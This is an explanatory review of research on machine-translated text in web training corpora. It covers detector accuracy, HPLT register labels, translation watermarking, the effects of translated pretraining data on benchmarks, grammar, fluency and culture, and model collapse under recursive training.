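Filtering lowers the machine-translated share of a corpus only if the detector flags a larger share of machine translations than of human text. Gemini did not do this on English legislation, so filtering with it would make the corpus worse. XLM-R flagged more than two-thirds of the machine-translated medical sentences but nearly as large a share of the human ones, so filtering with it would barely lower the machine-translated share. Given passages instead of sentences, XLM-R would have removed nearly all the machine translation, but also a quarter of the human text. A developer needs both rates, measured on text like the corpus, to decide whether a filter is worth using.

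### Bad translations are easier to find

Yemanberhan and colleagues also scored each machine translation with COMET, which compares it with the source and a human reference. They then sorted the translations by quality and calculated how many each detector caught.

| Detector | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, with examples | 45–46% | 24–25% | 15–17% |
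| mDeBERTa, passages | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| XLM-R, passages | 82% | 80% | 83% |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| XLM-R, sentences | 70% | 69% | 74% |

The prompted models and mDeBERTa with passages mainly detected the bad translations. XLM-R did equally well at every level of translation quality, so this bias is avoidable. The sentence detectors' detection rates were also steady across levels, but this is less impressive because they also flagged 40% to 67% of human sentences in English.

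A detector that catches bad translations more often than good ones distorts any estimate based on it. Suppose a sample contains 100 bad and 100 good machine translations. A prompted model would detect about 46 of the bad ones and 16 of the good ones, so good translations would appear to be about a quarter of the total instead of half. If translation systems then improved until all 200 were good, the model would detect only about 32, and the amount of machine translation would seem to have halved.

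Dividing the count by the detection rate, as in the correction for AI text described earlier, solves this only if the test set has the same mix of translation quality as the corpus. A rate measured on old translations will be too high for new ones, so the corrected estimate will be too low. This could matter a great deal for languages in which machine translation has recently improved.

### Does HPLT's machine-translation label give a share?

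HPLT's labels give only a wide range for the share of English documents classed as machine translation, from 3.3% to 26.9%. A classifier sorts documents into registers, which are kinds of text such as news, instructions and discussion, and machine translation is one of the nine main registers. Burchell and colleagues report that 3.3% of English documents in version 2 have only the machine translation label and another 23.6% have several labels, but they don't say how many of the latter include machine translation.

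*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) counted tokens in a version of the English data with fewer cleaning steps. About 306 billion tokens had the machine-translation label, or 11% of the total for the nine main registers. Longer documents or the lighter cleaning could explain why this is higher than 3.3%.

Both figures depend on a classifier whose accuracy on machine translation is unclear. Annotators sorted its training material, 72,504 documents in 16 languages, into 25 registers, according to *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024). Burchell and colleagues give an average F1 of 77% for the five languages used in training and 66% for eleven others, but these averages cover all the registers. The annotators could label a page as machine-translated only if they noticed that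 it was, so the classifier probably learned to recognize clumsy translations and misses many fluent ones.

Burchell and colleagues suggest using the label as a filter, but say that HPLT removed little machine-generated text because detecting it is still difficult. In version 3, Oepen and colleagues extended the register labels to 104 languages. Anyone could now count the documents labelled as machine translation in each language, but the original training set had no documents in most of these languages.

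### Evidence from outside the wording

A filter can also check whether a sentence appears in other languages, using the multi-way parallelism that Thompson and colleagues measured. This works on fluent translations because it doesn't depend on mistakes. For example, a developer could discard every sentence that appears in eight or more languages, the group with the lowest quality scores in their study. But this would also remove the English originals, along with human translations of scripture, and it would miss any translation whose other versions weren't crawled.

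Round-trip translation creates a second version of a text for comparison instead of searching for one. Yemanberhan and colleagues describe a method by Nguyen-Son and colleagues (2021) that translates a text into another language and back, then measures how similar the result is to the original. Machine-translated wording should change less than human wording. The method works better on text from unfamiliar translation systems than detectors trained on one system do, but researchers have tested it mainly on high-resource languages. It also needs two translations of every passage, which would be expensive for a corpus of billions of pages.

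Watermarking avoids the guesswork by marking translations as a system produces them. Venugopal and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted to keep Google's translator from being trained on its own output. For each source sentence, their system listed 100 possible translations. A secret function turned each one into a string of 0s and 1s, and the system favored translations with unusually many 1s, as long as they weren't much worse than the top-ranked one.

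To check a document, the developer applies the same function and counts the 1s. Ordinary text should produce about as many 1s as 0s. If a document yields $n$ digits, of which $x$ are 1s, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For 550 1s among 1,000 digits, this is about 0.0009. Venugopal and colleagues counted a document as watermarked if the probability was below 5%.

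They tested the method on translations from English into Arabic, French, Hindi and Turkish, and accepted a loss of 0.2 BLEU points. It identified 85% of the French text by word count and more than 90% in the other languages, and wrongly flagged 1.8% to 5.6% of unmarked text. Changing one word scrambles the digits for the whole sentence. A more robust version applies the function to runs of three to five words, so an edit affects only the runs that contain it. It identified 77% of the French text and wrongly flagged 3.5% to 7.5% of unmarked text.

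Repetition loops could cause false positives in the sturdier version of the watermark. The same run of words always produces the same digits, so a page that repeats a phrase hundreds of times repeats its digits too. If those digits happen to include more 1s than 0s, the page could look watermarked even if another system wrote it.

Watermarks can identify fluent translations as long as the system has several good wordings to choose from. Each developer can find only its own marked output, because detection requires a secret function that developers don't share. The method can't identify translations from systems without a watermark or anything published before the marking began.

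### Is it enough to catch the bad translations?

Arase and Zhou argue that machine translations good enough to pass as human don't reduce the quality of web data, so there is no need to detect them. When they removed the sentences their classifier did detect, a language model trained on the rest had 17.8% lower perplexity than one trained on everything. This supports removing bad translations but doesn't show that good ones are harmless.

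A sentence can also sound human-written and still be wrong. The Dutch translation that added North Korea to a sentence about a missile program reads normally, and a detector given only the Dutch text can't identify the name as an addition. Fluent translations may also change which topics a corpus covers. If much of the text in a small language consists of translated tips for boat owners, a model trained on it will learn mostly what English-language advertisers publish, even if the sentences sound natural.

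Detecting only the bad translations is probably enough for an English pretraining corpus, because the rest are a small part of the text. It isn't enough for measuring how much machine translation the web contains, or for training a translation model, which could learn its own earlier errors from fluent output.

Filtering is hardest in low-resource languages because developers can't spare the human text it discards. If half of a conversational Swahili corpus were machine-translated, filtering with mDeBERTa would reduce that share to 38% and discard 40% of the human text. XLM-R would reduce it to 14% and discard 19%. In Afrikaans, mDeBERTa would reduce it to 5% and discard only 7%. Developers working in small languages should therefore test several detectors on a labeled sample before filtering, and keep the flagged text in case the detector is wrong.

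## What does training on machine-translated text do to a language model?

Training on machine-translated text can raise a language model's scores on standard tests, especially in languages with little text of their own, but it tends to weaken the model's grammar and its knowledge of idioms and local culture. These findings come mostly from experiments in which researchers chose the source text and the translation system. Translations scraped from the web are usually worse, and there is much less evidence about them.

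### The experiments

The basic experiment is to train one model on translations and another on native text (text first written in the language), then give both the same tests. Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) did this with models of 28 and 85 million parameters in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*. They translated crawled English pages into Hindi and Gujarati, and Hindi and Gujarati pages into English.

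Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, worked on a much larger scale. They translated about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for educational value, into nine languages, including French, Arabic, Swahili and Welsh. With the English originals, this made a 1.7-trillion-token corpus called TransWebEdu. They used a small version of NLLB-200, partly to see whether noisy translations would be good enough. The model translated one sentence at a time with greedy decoding, and a program joined the sentences back into documents.

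Velasco and Roque (2025) asked in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* whether larger models learn more of the language from machine translations or just more of the translator's quirks. They translated English into Indonesian and Tamil, then trained GPT-2 models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. Their machine translator scored 38.7 BLEU for Indonesian but only 4.6 for Tamil. BLEU scores for different languages aren't directly comparable, but the Tamil translations were probably poor.

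In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) studied the effect of the source language. She trained separate 125-million-parameter models for each of 24 languages, using English text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from that language.

The largest corpus comes from Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*. They translated 155 million highly rated English web pages into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese portion has 178 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion tokens of Maltese web text in HPLT 3.0. To test the data, they trained 2.15-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and compared them with models trained on HPLT 2.0.

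### Scores on standard tests

TransWebLLM, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on TransWebEdu, did about as well as models trained on much more text. The table shows average accuracy on tests of understanding and common-sense reasoning.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Swahili | Welsh | French | Nine non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 44.4% | 38.7% | 46.1% | 43.8% |
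| Gemma 2 | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 40.2% | 32.3% | 49.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 38.0% | 31.8% | 48.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 38.3% | 31.8% | 44.1% | 40.4% |

TransWebLLM led most clearly in Swahili and Welsh, for which the other developers probably had little text. The models differ in many ways besides their use of translations, so the table shows that translated text can produce a competitive model but doesn't show that it is better than native text.

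The scores also don't show broad factual knowledge. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, TransWebLLM averaged 25.7%, barely better than guessing, while Qwen2.5 averaged 47.3%. Wang and colleagues then trained TransWebLLM further on a mixture that included ordinary web text, multiple-choice questions written from web pages, code, and questions with answers. Its score rose to 32.3%, so part of the problem may have been the test's format.

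Idahl and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same architecture, tokenizer and amount of training for every model. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the native-text models' final score after about 28 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. At 100 billion tokens, the translation-trained models scored about 15% higher in relative terms. Each version was trained only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

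Better translations barely changed these scores. In Swedish, Idahl and colleagues compared small OPUS-MT models with two versions of Tower+, the larger of which has 72 billion parameters. Human raters in other languages had preferred Tower+'s translations by a wide margin, yet the language models trained on the three sets of translations scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues also found little difference when they replaced NLLB with Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model. The average score over four languages was 46.7% with Mistral's translations and 47.2% with NLLB's.

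### Good translations or good English?

As Idahl and colleagues acknowledge, the higher quality of their English source text could explain the whole gain. Their experiment changed two things at once:

| | Selected for quality | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Too little in many languages | HPLT 2.0 |
| Machine-translated | MultiSynt/MT, TransWebEdu | Scraped translations |

The comparison was between text translated from strictly filtered English and native text that was filtered less strictly, so it doesn't isolate the effect of translation. One way to isolate it would be to filter the native text as strictly as the English.

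Two of the smaller experiments come closer to this. Doshi and colleagues took their source pages and native text from the same crawled collection, and Kunz compared translated pages from FineWeb2 with native English pages from FineWeb. Translation did some harm in both. Doshi and colleagues' 85-million-parameter Hindi model averaged 74.3% on understanding tasks when trained on translations and 77.6% when trained on native text. For English translated from Hindi, the averages were 71.8% and 76.9%.

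The pages in each pair of corpora covered different subjects, so even these comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of translation. But they fit the view that translation makes training text somewhat worse, and that starting with much better source text can more than make up for it.

Filtering the translations recovered part of the loss. Doshi and colleagues trained a very small language model on native text and discarded the translated documents that it predicted poorly. The Hindi average rose to 76.6%, and the English average to 74.6%.

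The tests may also favor text translated from English, because many of them are translations of English tests. Idahl and colleagues represented test questions and documents as vectors, then found the 20 documents closest in meaning to each question. If translated and native documents had covered the tests equally well, about half of the 20 would have been translations. The actual share was 82% for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 53% for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. So a corpus translated from English may help partly because it covers the subjects that English-speaking test writers chose. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. When the researchers removed English pages that shared distinctive word sequences with the tests and trained a smaller model on the rest, its scores didn't change noticeably.

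### Predicting native text

A model's loss on native text is a more direct test of how well it has learned the language, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of questions. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is the same measure on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perplexity of 15 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about one in 15, on a geometric average.

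Kunz found that every model trained on translations predicted native English worse than the model trained on native English. With one gigabyte of training text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on FineWeb pages. The 19 models trained on a full gigabyte of translated text had perplexities from 21.0 for Swedish to 26.0 for Ukrainian. This test favors the native model, whose training text also came from FineWeb. The gap was smaller on travel articles from Wikivoyage, where the native model's perplexity was 15.6 and the best translated-text model's was 16.9.

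Models were better at predicting native English if Gemma was good at translating from their source language. The correlation between translation quality and perplexity was −0.86 on Wikimedia articles. Perplexity seems to reflect translation quality, unlike the multiple-choice tests. But languages that Gemma translates well also tend to have larger and more varied collections of web pages, which could explain some of the correlation.

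Translated English also differs recognizably by source language, which is what "dialects" in the paper's title refers to. A model trained on translations from one language was better at predicting translations from languages with similar grammar. The effect was small (a correlation of about −0.25 between similarity and perplexity), and some of it may come from subject matter. For instance, text translated from Telugu was unusually hard for most models to predict and contained almost twice as many personal names as native English text. Models trained on translations from nearby languages such as Kannada did better on it, perhaps because the same names appear in both.

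Larger models can learn more from translations, and not only their quirks. Velasco and Roque trained models only on translations and found that larger models had lower loss on native Indonesian and Tamil text, except for the largest Tamil model trained on simplified text.

In a second experiment, Velasco and Roque had Llama 3.1 rewrite the English in plainer language before translation. This made the resulting models worse at predicting native text at every size, even though simpler sentences should be easier to translate. Velasco and Roque blame the loss of variety, since simplification reduced the number of distinct words in the English from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. Llama's errors may also have contributed. In one example, it replaced a line about keyboard shortcuts with a request for output free of grammatical errors.

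### Grammar

Models trained only on translations usually do worse on tests of grammar. The table shows results from three experiments. The first row is a correlation with human judgments, multiplied by 100. The other rows give the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

| Language and model size | Native text only | Translations only | Translations, then native text |
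|---|---|---|---|
| English from Hindi, 85 million | 40.3 | 34.0 | 35.8 |
| Indonesian, 774 million | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Tamil, 774 million | 70.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| English from Swedish, 125 million | 75.4% | 74.4% | – |
| English from Javanese, 125 million | 75.4% | 69.0% | – |

The largest Indonesian model did no better than guessing after training on translations alone. But individual scores are noisy, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single difference of a few points. For example, the 355-million-parameter model trained on native Tamil text scored 62.8%, below both the 124-million-parameter version (71.5%) and the translated-text model of the same size (65.5%).

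The source language may matter more for grammar than the quality of the translation. In Kunz's experiment, models trained on text translated into English scored higher on English grammar when the source language's grammar was closer to English, with a correlation of 0.61 at one gigabyte of text. The rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few languages may account for much of the effect. Translation quality didn't predict grammar scores. Models trained on only 100 megabytes showed no clear grammar deficit, and those trained on translations from Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi slightly outscored the one trained on native English. A small experiment could therefore miss a problem that appears with more training.

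TransWebLLM scored 67.2% on a French grammar test and 63.0% on a French vocabulary test, the lowest of the models that Wang and colleagues compared. CroissantLLM, a model of the same size trained on French and English, scored 79.8% and 78.2%. The reported percentages are consistent with 119 questions per test, so small differences mean little, but TransWebLLM's deficits of 15 and 18 questions are harder to dismiss. On the general French tests, TransWebLLM scored slightly higher than CroissantLLM.

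### Fluency

Multiple-choice tests only require a model to pick an answer, so they can't show whether it writes well. Idahl and colleagues therefore had their models continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages. The language model DeepSeek V3.1 compared each continuation with one from a model trained on native text.

The quality of the translations now mattered. Models trained on Tower+ translations wrote more fluently than those trained on OPUS-MT translations, and human raters had also rated the Tower+ translations higher. All of these models did at least as well as the model trained on native text.

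Human readers, who compared pairs of continuations without knowing which model had written which, gave a different result. The native-text model won more comparisons than the translated-text models in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and fewer only in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. But there were just 482 human judgments, including 243 for Swedish and 20 for Spanish. DeepSeek, the automatic judge, may also have missed unnatural wording that a native speaker would notice. It is therefore still unclear whether the translated-text models write as fluently as DeepSeek's judgments suggest, though the human votes give some reason to doubt it.

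Machine-translated text can also affect fluency later in training, when a model learns to follow instructions from example answers. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reports that even a small amount of it at this stage can measurably reduce a Norwegian model's fluency. The choice of translation system mattered here too, and Tower+ led to the most fluent model.

### Idiom and culture

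Translating a web page doesn't change what it is about. A corpus translated from English into Norwegian can teach a model the Norwegian words for things English speakers write about, but it will rarely mention Norwegian television and will contain few idioms that have no English equivalent.

Idahl and colleagues tested this with four models that differed only in their Norwegian training text. Two were trained on native text and two on translations. The native-text models did better at completing Norwegian idioms and at answering quiz questions from NRK, the public broadcaster. They led on both tests at every checkpoint, in both written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk. They also had a higher average score across all 33 Norwegian tasks.

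The models trained on translated text scored higher than those trained on native Norwegian text on two tests of common sense and elementary science that people had adapted from English. This supports the suspicion that a test's origin affects which training text looks better. A developer who used only adapted tests would conclude that native Norwegian text was the worse choice.

Indonesian shows the same pattern. TransWebLLM beat Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on the general Indonesian tests, but scored only 48.8% on COPAL-ID, where guessing scores 50%. Native speakers wrote that test from scratch, and its questions about cause and effect depend on local customs. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 did only slightly better, at 52.5% and 53.3%, while Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 62.6%.

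Velasco and Roque found that the effect of pretraining on translations depended on the task. After pretraining on translations, their largest Indonesian model scored 61.6% at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 56.6% after pretraining on native text. At recognizing toxic comments, it scored 45.2% with translations and 54.7% with native text. A model with no pretraining scored 41.0% on toxic comments, so pretraining on translations helped only a little there. They also trained every model for these tasks on translated examples, which may have given the models pretrained on translations an advantage.

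### Adding native text

Further training on native text recovers much of the performance lost by training on translations. Doshi and colleagues took models trained on translated text and trained them further on native text equal to 10% of the original amount. In Hindi, the average score on understanding tasks rose from 76.6% to 77.5%, almost the same as with native text alone. In Gujarati, it rose from 79.6% to 80.2%, slightly above the native-text model's 80.0%. The comparison slightly favors the models with further training, because they were trained on 10% more text in total than the native-text models.

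Wang and colleagues continued training TransWebLLM on a mixture that contained about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text, less than 3% of its total training tokens. The model's scores rose from 67.2% to 73.1% on French grammar, from 63.0% to 76.5% on French vocabulary, and from 48.8% to 57.6% on the Indonesian culture test. Its scores on the general tests rose by less than one point on average. No control model received the same extra training on translations alone, but the gains were largest where one would expect native text to help most.

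Velasco and Roque found that translations usefully supplement native text, which matters for languages that have little of it. Models trained first on translations and then on native text predicted new native text better than models trained only on the same native text. In Tamil, models that finished on 2.5 billion native tokens even beat those trained on 5 billion native tokens and no translations. Training in this order also improved grammar, as the earlier table shows. Toxicity detection improved less, with the largest Indonesian model rising from 45.2% to 48.3%, still well short of the native-text model.

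To use this method, a developer has to know which documents are translations. In a crawled corpus, translations are mixed with native text from the start and are usually unlabeled.

### Why scraped translations are different

TransWebEdu and MultiSynt/MT both start from English that a classifier had rated highly. The widely translated articles that Thompson and colleagues found were mostly low-quality, and some of the systems that translated them were probably much worse than NLLB. Results from the two datasets, which used modern translators, therefore don't carry over to low-quality text translated by older systems.

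The supposedly native text in these experiments comes from HPLT, which still contains machine-generated text. The MultiSynt/MT models may therefore have beaten models trained on a mixture of native text and scraped translations, and bad translations could even have lowered the HPLT models' scores. Finding out would require measuring how much of HPLT is translated in each of the five languages.

Myntti and colleagues ran the closest test of scraped translations, using HPLT's labels to sort English web pages by type. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each type, using up to 100 billion tokens, and averaged its results on nine standard benchmarks. The model trained on pages labeled as machine translation was among the worst, along with those trained on song lyrics and on advertising and other commercial pages. Models trained on instructions and descriptions did best among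 the single types, but a model trained on a random sample of the whole corpus did better still.

This is evidence that scraped translations are poor training text when used alone, but not that translation caused the low score. The classifier probably detects clumsy translations more often than fluent ones, so the sample may represent the worst of them. Many of the pages may also have been advertisements, which did badly even without the translation label. Myntti and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of the better types, but none included machine translation. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much harm a small share of machine-translated text would do.

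The obvious test is to remove the translations from a crawled corpus and train again. Arase and Zhou's 2013 experiment did this on a small scale, but with an older kind of language model and with statistical translations that were easy to recognize. A modern version would need at least three models of the same size:

- one trained on the corpus as crawled
- one trained on the corpus without the detected translations
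- one trained on the corpus after removing the same amount of text at random

The third model would show whether any change came from removing translations or from having less text. In a low-resource language, the loss of text could easily matter more than the improvement in quality.

### Training translation systems

Bad sentence pairs in a parallel corpus harm a translation system more directly, because the system learns from them which output belongs with which input. In a 2018 study, Khayrallah and Koehn added five kinds of artificial noise to a training corpus: misaligned sentences, scrambled word order, text in the wrong language, untranslated sentences and very short segments. The noise generally harmed neural systems more than statistical ones.

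None of those five kinds was machine translation. A decent machine translation makes a much better training pair than a misaligned sentence, even if its wording is unnatural. But filters that look for mismatched meaning don't remove it, so a new system can learn the wording of an older one.

Doshi and colleagues trained models on English and Hindi together, with either native or translated Hindi, and tested them on translation. They scored the output with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a reference translation. The English-to-Hindi score fell from 46.6 with native Hindi to 44.1 or 45.7 with translated Hindi, depending on whether the Hindi documents were translations of the English ones in the same corpus. The Hindi-to-English score fell less, from 51.7 to 50.6 or 51.3. This difference is consistent with translated text mainly making the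 models worse at writing Hindi. The evidence is limited, though, because the same experiment with Gujarati showed no consistent loss, and these were small language models, not dedicated translation systems.

### Did the models repeat themselves?

None of these experiments appears to have measured how often the trained models fall into repetition loops. A looped continuation would probably have done worse in the fluency comparisons, but they don't report loops separately. So there is no direct evidence on whether training on fluent machine translation makes a model loop more or less.

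The experiments also provide little evidence about training on looped translations, because some of them used methods that would remove loops. Velasco and Roque discarded any document in which a translated sentence had more than twice as many tokens as its source. If a 20-token sentence turned into a 300-token loop, they would discard the whole document. This test is better than measuring the percentage of a page that is repeated, since a single looped sentence fails it, but it requires the source text. Idahl and colleagues asked human raters to penalize repetition when comparing translation systems, although each rater saw only ten documents.

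The perplexity filter that Doshi and colleagues used could keep repetition loops and throw out unusual but correct writing if it discards only documents that are hard to predict. A long loop can have very low perplexity because of self-reinforcement.

Wang and colleagues appear to have used no repetition filter. TransWebEdu contains about 97 million documents in each language. If NLLB looped on one sentence in 10,000 and each document had 50 sentences, about 0.5% of the documents, or nearly half a million per language, would contain a loop. TransWebLLM still scored well on standard tests, which suggests that loops at a rate like this don't ruin a model's performance on them. To find out whether the loops make a model repeat itself, someone would have to count the loops in TransWebEdu, train a second model without them, and compare the two models' output.

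## Does the damage grow when models train on the output of earlier models?

The damage can grow if each model trains only on the previous model's output. In experiments that kept the original text in the training set, the damage mostly leveled off, although rare words and expressions may still become scarcer. Most of this research uses small English language models or simple mathematical models, so there is much less evidence about translation systems and low-resource languages.

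### How rare content disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, models lose information about rare content. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

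Rare content can disappear even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often people use each expression, and one expression has frequency $q$. If the model writes $M$ expressions, the chance that this one never appears is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}$$

An expression that should appear once in a model's output has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. A new model that trains only on this output can't learn the missing expression, so no later generation will use it either. If the expression does appear, the new model learns its frequency from that one sample, and the expression can still be lost in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. An expression that should appear 100 times would almost certainly still be in use after five rounds.

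Real models add other errors. A network may be too simple to represent the data, or training may fail to find the best settings. The model then produces text that people wouldn't write, such as repetition loops, and the next model learns it as normal text.

### Ten generations of Wikipedia text

In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block and had it generate the next 64 tokens, using beam search with a beam width of five. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran the experiment five times.

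When they kept none of the original training text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. (The paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the first model, without explaining the difference.)

Perplexity didn't keep rising, though. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of the study, it rose, fell slightly and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), using values from the published curves, describes a sharp rise within one generation, then a plateau. By this measure, most of the damage came from the first round of training on machine text.

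The output continued to change. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture. The model labeled generation 9 listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits, and its output ended at "yellow".

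The prompts may have limited the damage. They came from the original articles in every round, so human writing still influenced the output even when the training set contained none. A model writing without prompts might have degraded more.

### Were repeated phrases to blame?

Shumailov and colleagues used a small model, open-ended text and beam search, a combination that tends to cause repetition loops. They found many repeated phrases in the generated data, and reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0 to test whether the repetition explained the collapse.

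With the penalty for repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original and the models remained at least as prone to collapse, which suggests that repetition was not the main cause. Shumailov and colleagues explain that the penalty forced each model to choose lower-scoring continuations, which made the next model worse.

This result shows that a strong repetition penalty doesn't prevent collapse, but not that the repeated phrases were harmless. The penalty also discourages ordinary reuse of words, so the next model was trained on text that was unnatural in a different way. That model would have been bad at predicting real Wikipedia articles even if removing the loops had helped.

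A better test would keep the decoding rule the same and train one model on the generated data with looped passages removed. A second model would train on the same data with an equal amount of text removed at random. If both models did equally badly, the loops would not be the cause of the damage.

Experiments that generate text by sampling provide better evidence that collapse doesn't require loops, because sampling produces far fewer of them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), models sampled at a temperature of 1 still got worse when each trained only on the previous one's output.

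### Replacing text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model generated another dataset of the same size. In one version of the experiment they replaced the previous dataset with the new one, and in the other they added it to all the earlier text. The table converts their reported losses to perplexity.

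| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth model, adding | Fourth model, replacing | Tenth model, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | – |

Adding text also gave later models more to train on. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the data each time but made the new dataset as large as the accumulated one. The fourth GPT-2 model then had a perplexity of 8.8, better than with a fixed amount of replaced text but still much worse than the first model, so keeping the original stories helped in a way that more data alone did not.

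However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in TinyStories, so even the first round of training used machine text. The experiment shows the value of keeping the text that a model is supposed to imitate, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The low-temperature result is worrying for translation because translation systems also favor the most probable output. But a translation system, unlike a story generator, works from a source sentence, which should keep the content varied even if the wording becomes more uniform.

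Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If every round produces the same number of examples, the expected error after $n$ rounds is the first model's error multiplied by

$$n \ \text{ when replacing}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64 \ \text{ when adding}$$

After ten rounds, the error multiplier is 10 if each new batch replaces the old data and 1.55 if the batches accumulate. Accumulating keeps the error bounded because batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. If each dataset replaces the last but dataset size grows linearly, the multiplier is $1 + 1/2 + \ldots + 1/n$, which grows slowly but without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) similarly finds that the sample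 must grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse when a model's estimates are unbiased.

The proof assumes that each round's errors are random and independent, so they partly cancel out. But a translator's errors are often consistent. It may translate an idiom too literally every time, and a new system that learns this error may add to it. Suppose each generation's output shifts one unit in the same direction from its training data. After ten generations, a model would be 9 units off with replacement and 1.9 with accumulation. Accumulation still greatly reduces the total shift, but the shift no longer has an upper limit.

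### A small language after four years

Suppose a language has 1 million human-written sentences on the web and gains 500,000 machine-translated ones a year. After four years, all the human text is still there, but it makes up only a third of the 3 million sentences.

If an idiom occurs ten times in the human text and never in the translations, adding the translations would lower its frequency from 10 per million sentences to 3.3. Training data that included all the text would still contain all ten examples, but a random sample of a million sentences would contain about three. If each year's translations replaced all earlier text, the idiom would be gone after the first year.

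Schaeffer and colleagues say that sampling from a growing pool is perhaps the most realistic of these arrangements. They report that test loss appears to stabilize in this case, but that no mathematical theory covers it. Test loss is an average over all text, so it could stay flat while a model loses idioms.

Old text stays in circulation. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a 2023 Common Crawl snapshot contained many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016. In RedPajama, an open training corpus, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Developers can also use stored copies of the web from before ChatGPT, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already have them. For low-resource languages, those copies are a less reliable source of human-written text because they may already contain a lot of machine translation.

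*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) offers detection as another solution. But its experiments used text generated by language models, and fluent machine translations are harder to detect.

### Can a small amount of machine text do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that it can, even when real data remains in the mixture. In their simplest case, again linear regression, the error on real data is approximately

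$$\text{error} \approx \sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values the model must learn, $n$ is the total number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in them, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data differs from the real data. More examples reduce the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling if the share and quality of the synthetic data stay the same.

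This is how as little as 1% synthetic data can cause "strong collapse". The error floor may be very low. With $p = 0.01$ and both $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ equal to 1, it is 0.0001, which matters only once there are around 10,000 examples for every value the model must learn. At that point, extra data stops improving the model, though the model doesn't become useless.

The comparison is with a dataset of the same size that contains only real data. Developers working on a low-resource language don't have such a dataset, so they must choose between a small amount of human text and the same text plus translations. The next table applies the formula to the four-year example, in which translations outnumber human sentences two to one. It uses $c^2 = 0.1$, which represents fairly good translations, and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

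| Human examples per value to learn | Error with human text only | Error with translations added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.048 |

The same translations help a model when human text is scarce but harm it when human text is plentiful. This may be why single-generation experiments have found benefits from translated text while Dohmatob and colleagues found harm. It also suggests that developers should stop using the translations once they have enough human text, which requires knowing which documents are translations.

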